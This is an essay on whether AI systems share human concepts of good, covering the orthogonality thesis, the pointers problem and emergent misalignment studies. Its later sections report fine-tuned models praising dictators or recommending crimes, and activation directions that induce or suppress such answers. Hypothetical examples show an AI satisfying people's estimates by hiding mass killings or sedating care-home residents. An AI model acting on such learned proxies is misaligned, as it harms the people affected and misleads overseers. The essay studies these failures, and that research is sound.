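People disagree about values more than they do about temperature. They share the concepts "cat" and "pain", as *Convergence of abstractions* points out, but often disagree about how "freedom" applies to a given situation. It also isn't obvious which concept an AI should aim at. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, Wentworth argues that "human values" and "goodness" differ in how people use the terms and where the concepts come from.

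The May 2026 post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* discusses some people's belief that Claude Opus 3, a language model from Anthropic, has learned a general and possibly natural concept of good. If they are right, handing important decisions to AI systems would be safer, and not doing so might even be risky, because people could retrain the systems towards narrower goals. But if the model's concept resembles ours only because of similar data and pressures, it might agree with ours in most cases and fail when a powerful system relies on it. The post leaves open which is true.

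The readers were divided too. The one who works on natural abstractions guessed that "good" is not a natural abstraction, but said it might be one for a learner trying to predict people. Another argued that human moral instincts are adaptations to life as an intelligent primate that cooperates in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals, so people in different cultures would share the concept of "good" but intelligent ants might not. A third replied that instincts determine what we want, while concepts determine how we classify things. For example, people are neither wholly selfish nor wholly altruistic, but have concepts of both.

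This last reply seems right, and it weakens the argument from evolution. An intelligent ant that studied people could learn what they mean by "fair" without caring about fairness. A language model is even better placed to learn this because its training data record much of our social history, so it probably has a fairly good concept of what people value. It is less certain whether the model keeps that concept through later training on something other than human writing, such as rewards for completing tasks.

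### Knowing a value and having it

Someone can understand a concept well and still have bad aims. A good con artist, for example, understands trust better than most honest people do. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues more generally that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A superintelligent machine could, for instance, have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

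David Hume held that beliefs, including beliefs about what is good, cannot move anyone to act without some desire. This supports the thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. Even if some moral beliefs motivate whoever holds them, a system might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. The second possibility is less relevant to a system that has learned human moral concepts, since it would presumably form some moral beliefs, but other desires could still override them.

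The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones training is likely to produce. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. This means we can't infer that an AI will pursue what we value just because it understands what we value. It doesn't tell us how often an AI trained on human writing would fail to pursue it.

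### Ghosts and mass graves

Developers who want a system to pursue what people value also have to specify the target. Wentworth discusses the difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. He models a person as choosing the action *a* that maximizes

E[*u*(*X*) | *a*],

where *u* measures how much the person values an outcome and *X* covers everything in the person's model of the world. Most of *X* is latent. People infer one another's happiness, for example, from what they see and hear. They care about the real state of such things, but they can act only on their estimates, which is why the formula contains an expectation, E.

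Suppose an AI shows people pictures of possible futures and asks them to rank the futures. They rank a future low if its pictures include news reports of mass graves, but they don't notice the killings in another future because its pictures don't show them. The AI could conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news, in which case it would have learned to satisfy people's estimates of how good the world is.

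Some human values also depend on things that don't exist. For example, a person may want the ghosts of their ancestors to be happy. If an AI adopts this person's model of the world, it will make bad predictions. If it keeps its own more accurate model, it may have no variable for ghosts, and then it is unclear what it would mean to satisfy the person's wish.

Natural abstractions would solve part of the problem. *The Pointers Problem* suggests that even an alien could recognise the pattern our concept of a tree refers to, because examining one tree helps to predict others. The AI could then use its own variable for trees in place of ours. But watching what people do won't always reveal how much they care about trees or anything else. If a person's choices never affect the happiness of strangers on another continent, those choices don't show how much the person values it. De Font-Reaulx's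 *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* calls predicting such values from a limited sample of behaviour the value generalization problem.

An optimist can reply that a system needs far fewer examples to aim at a concept it already has than to learn a new one. Suppose it has 1,000 candidate concepts and each well-chosen example rules out half of those remaining. Ten examples would be enough to find the right one, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A system without these concepts might need vastly more, although according to AISafety.info a little data should be enough if the missing value is a natural abstraction.

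This is a strong argument about how much effort it takes to teach an AI an aim, but the examples must still distinguish the intended concept from other candidates. "The patient is well" and "the doctor will say the patient is well" are both ordinary human concepts, and a capable system would have both. If a doctor supplied the labels, the second concept would fit them perfectly, including the doctor's mistakes. Having more human concepts wouldn't help, and more labels from the same doctor would favour the wrong concept.

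### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

The best evidence on whether training can attach a model's behaviour to a general moral concept comes from experiments in which training attached it to the wrong one. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took language models that had already learned to be helpful and harmless, and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about unrelated matters, an effect called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

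Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) compared the average internal activity of such a model during misaligned and aligned answers, and took the difference as a direction. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report that the directions from models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets mostly had cosines above 0.8 with one another. A direction from one fine-tuned model could also be used to suppress misaligned answers in others.

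The fine-tuned models had the same starting weights, so the direction they share is not convergence in the usual sense. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that Soligo and colleagues showed this direction only within one family of models, Qwen2.5. The result therefore suggests that the original model already had some general representation of bad behaviour, not that separately trained models develop the same one.

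Li and colleagues found that even fine-tuned copies of one model don't always share a direction.

| Model | First training set | Second training set | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice | Risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice | Insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice | Unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice | The same medical advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |

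The last row is the most revealing because only the format differed. In another test, the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the direction found in that model lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. Answers were also less harmful for questions that the original model represented as farther from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness.

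Nadaf found better evidence for a general concept in a model not yet fine-tuned to misbehave. He had the model process the same responses twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful. The differences in its internal activity overlapped substantially across four subjects, including code. Blocking these shared directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

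However, these results all come from one model with 14 billion weights. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which makes the lack of broad misalignment less surprising. The effect of the security-course framing also did not reappear in the model's answers. The models trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for those trained on the security-course version.

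The general concept may be a type of character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, describes an internal feature that promotes misalignment and responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features to stories about villains and domination in a sample of a million web documents. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models, and adjusting them could return misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour. Li and colleagues dispute that fine-tuning simply switches a model to an evil character, because models instructed to be evil didn't show the same dependence on distance.

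Other results suggest that part of the effect has nothing to do with a concept of evil. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. Perhaps any further training undoes some of a model's earlier safety training. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found emergent misalignment more brittle than earlier reports implied, and suggests that surface features of the training data may be partly responsible.

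These experiments still give some encouragement to an optimist who hopes that a few examples can teach a model good aims. Training on a narrow topic can apparently move a model along something like a general distinction between good and bad conduct. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that retraining misaligned models on good examples also improved their behaviour broadly across tasks. But the same distinction lets a small amount of bad data do broad damage, even if the model keeps its concept of good conduct. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* cites a 2026 result by Soligo and colleagues that general misalignment is easier for a model to learn than narrow misalignment.

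### The best of a thousand schedules

Even a system that acts on the right concept may have a slightly wrong version of it. Suppose an AI plans a care home's daily schedule and scores possible schedules using a concept it has learned of the residents being content. People would score every schedule between 0 and 10, and the AI's score matches theirs on 99% of ordinary schedules. The other 1% involve heavy sedation. People would give these schedules 0, but the AI gives them 11 because sedated residents never complain.

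If the AI picks a schedule at random, it has a 1% chance of choosing sedation. If it considers *n* random schedules and takes the one with the highest score, it will choose sedation whenever at least one of them includes it. The probability of that is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

The result depends on how the misjudged schedules score relative to the rest. The other columns show what it would be if the misjudged schedules had the same range of scores as the rest, or if they all scored below the rest.

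| Schedules considered | Errors score highest | Errors score like the rest | Errors score lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% | Almost 0 |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | Almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 1% | Almost 0 |

The learned concept is 99% accurate in every column, so we can't predict what a search will select from accuracy on ordinary cases. We have reason to expect errors among the highest-scoring schedules, because a schedule can get a very high score by being very good or by being misjudged, and there is a limit to how good a schedule can be. Greater accuracy helps less as the search considers more schedules. If the AI made errors on 0.1% of schedules instead of 1%, it would still choose sedation 63% of the time when considering 1,000.

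One remedy is to search less hard. If the AI picked at random from the best-scoring tenth of many schedules, it would choose sedation about 10% of the time, regardless of how many it considered. But it would also lose some of the benefit of searching.

A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, argues that an approximate account of human values is almost never good enough. It bases this on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people optimise for it. This conclusion seems too strong as a general rule, given the last two columns, but reasonable for a system that searches very widely. The post adds that even a perfect model of human judgement would not be enough, because the search would find options that look good to people but may not be. A commenter on *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* doubts that there is any single true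 account of human values that a system could safely optimise hard, and recommends studying values with cautious experiments, as in any other science.

A natural concept would be safer here than one that only resembles ours under present conditions, but it would not be completely safe. An approximate natural latent can translate badly in borderline cases, such as the coins that were almost fair, and a search might happen to favour those cases.

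### Finding the concept and checking its use

Convergence would make AI systems easier to interpret, monitor and instruct. For example, developers could state a goal in ordinary words and expect the model to understand most of it.

Some of these tools already work within limits. *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment* describes research in which directions for character traits helped to monitor and control emergent misalignment, and another study in which removing misalignment directions during training made it ten times rarer without harming performance on the intended task. But the Olmo result shows that a direction found in one fine-tuned model can make another worse, so developers would have to test each tool on the model they plan to use it with. Finding similar directions also doesn't show that models produce misaligned answers by the same mechanism. *Do Emergent Misalignment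 Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) treats this as a separate question and tests whether fine-tuned models rely on the same parts of their attention mechanism.

Sharing human concepts does not guarantee that an AI's aims are safe. A monitor might detect the concept of deception when the system is reading a spy novel, refusing to help with a fraud or planning one. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to trace how the system uses the concept when it chooses what to do. A monitor that had learned to recognise villains might also miss a harmful plan that no fictional villain has described, such as a care-home schedule that keeps everyone quiet.
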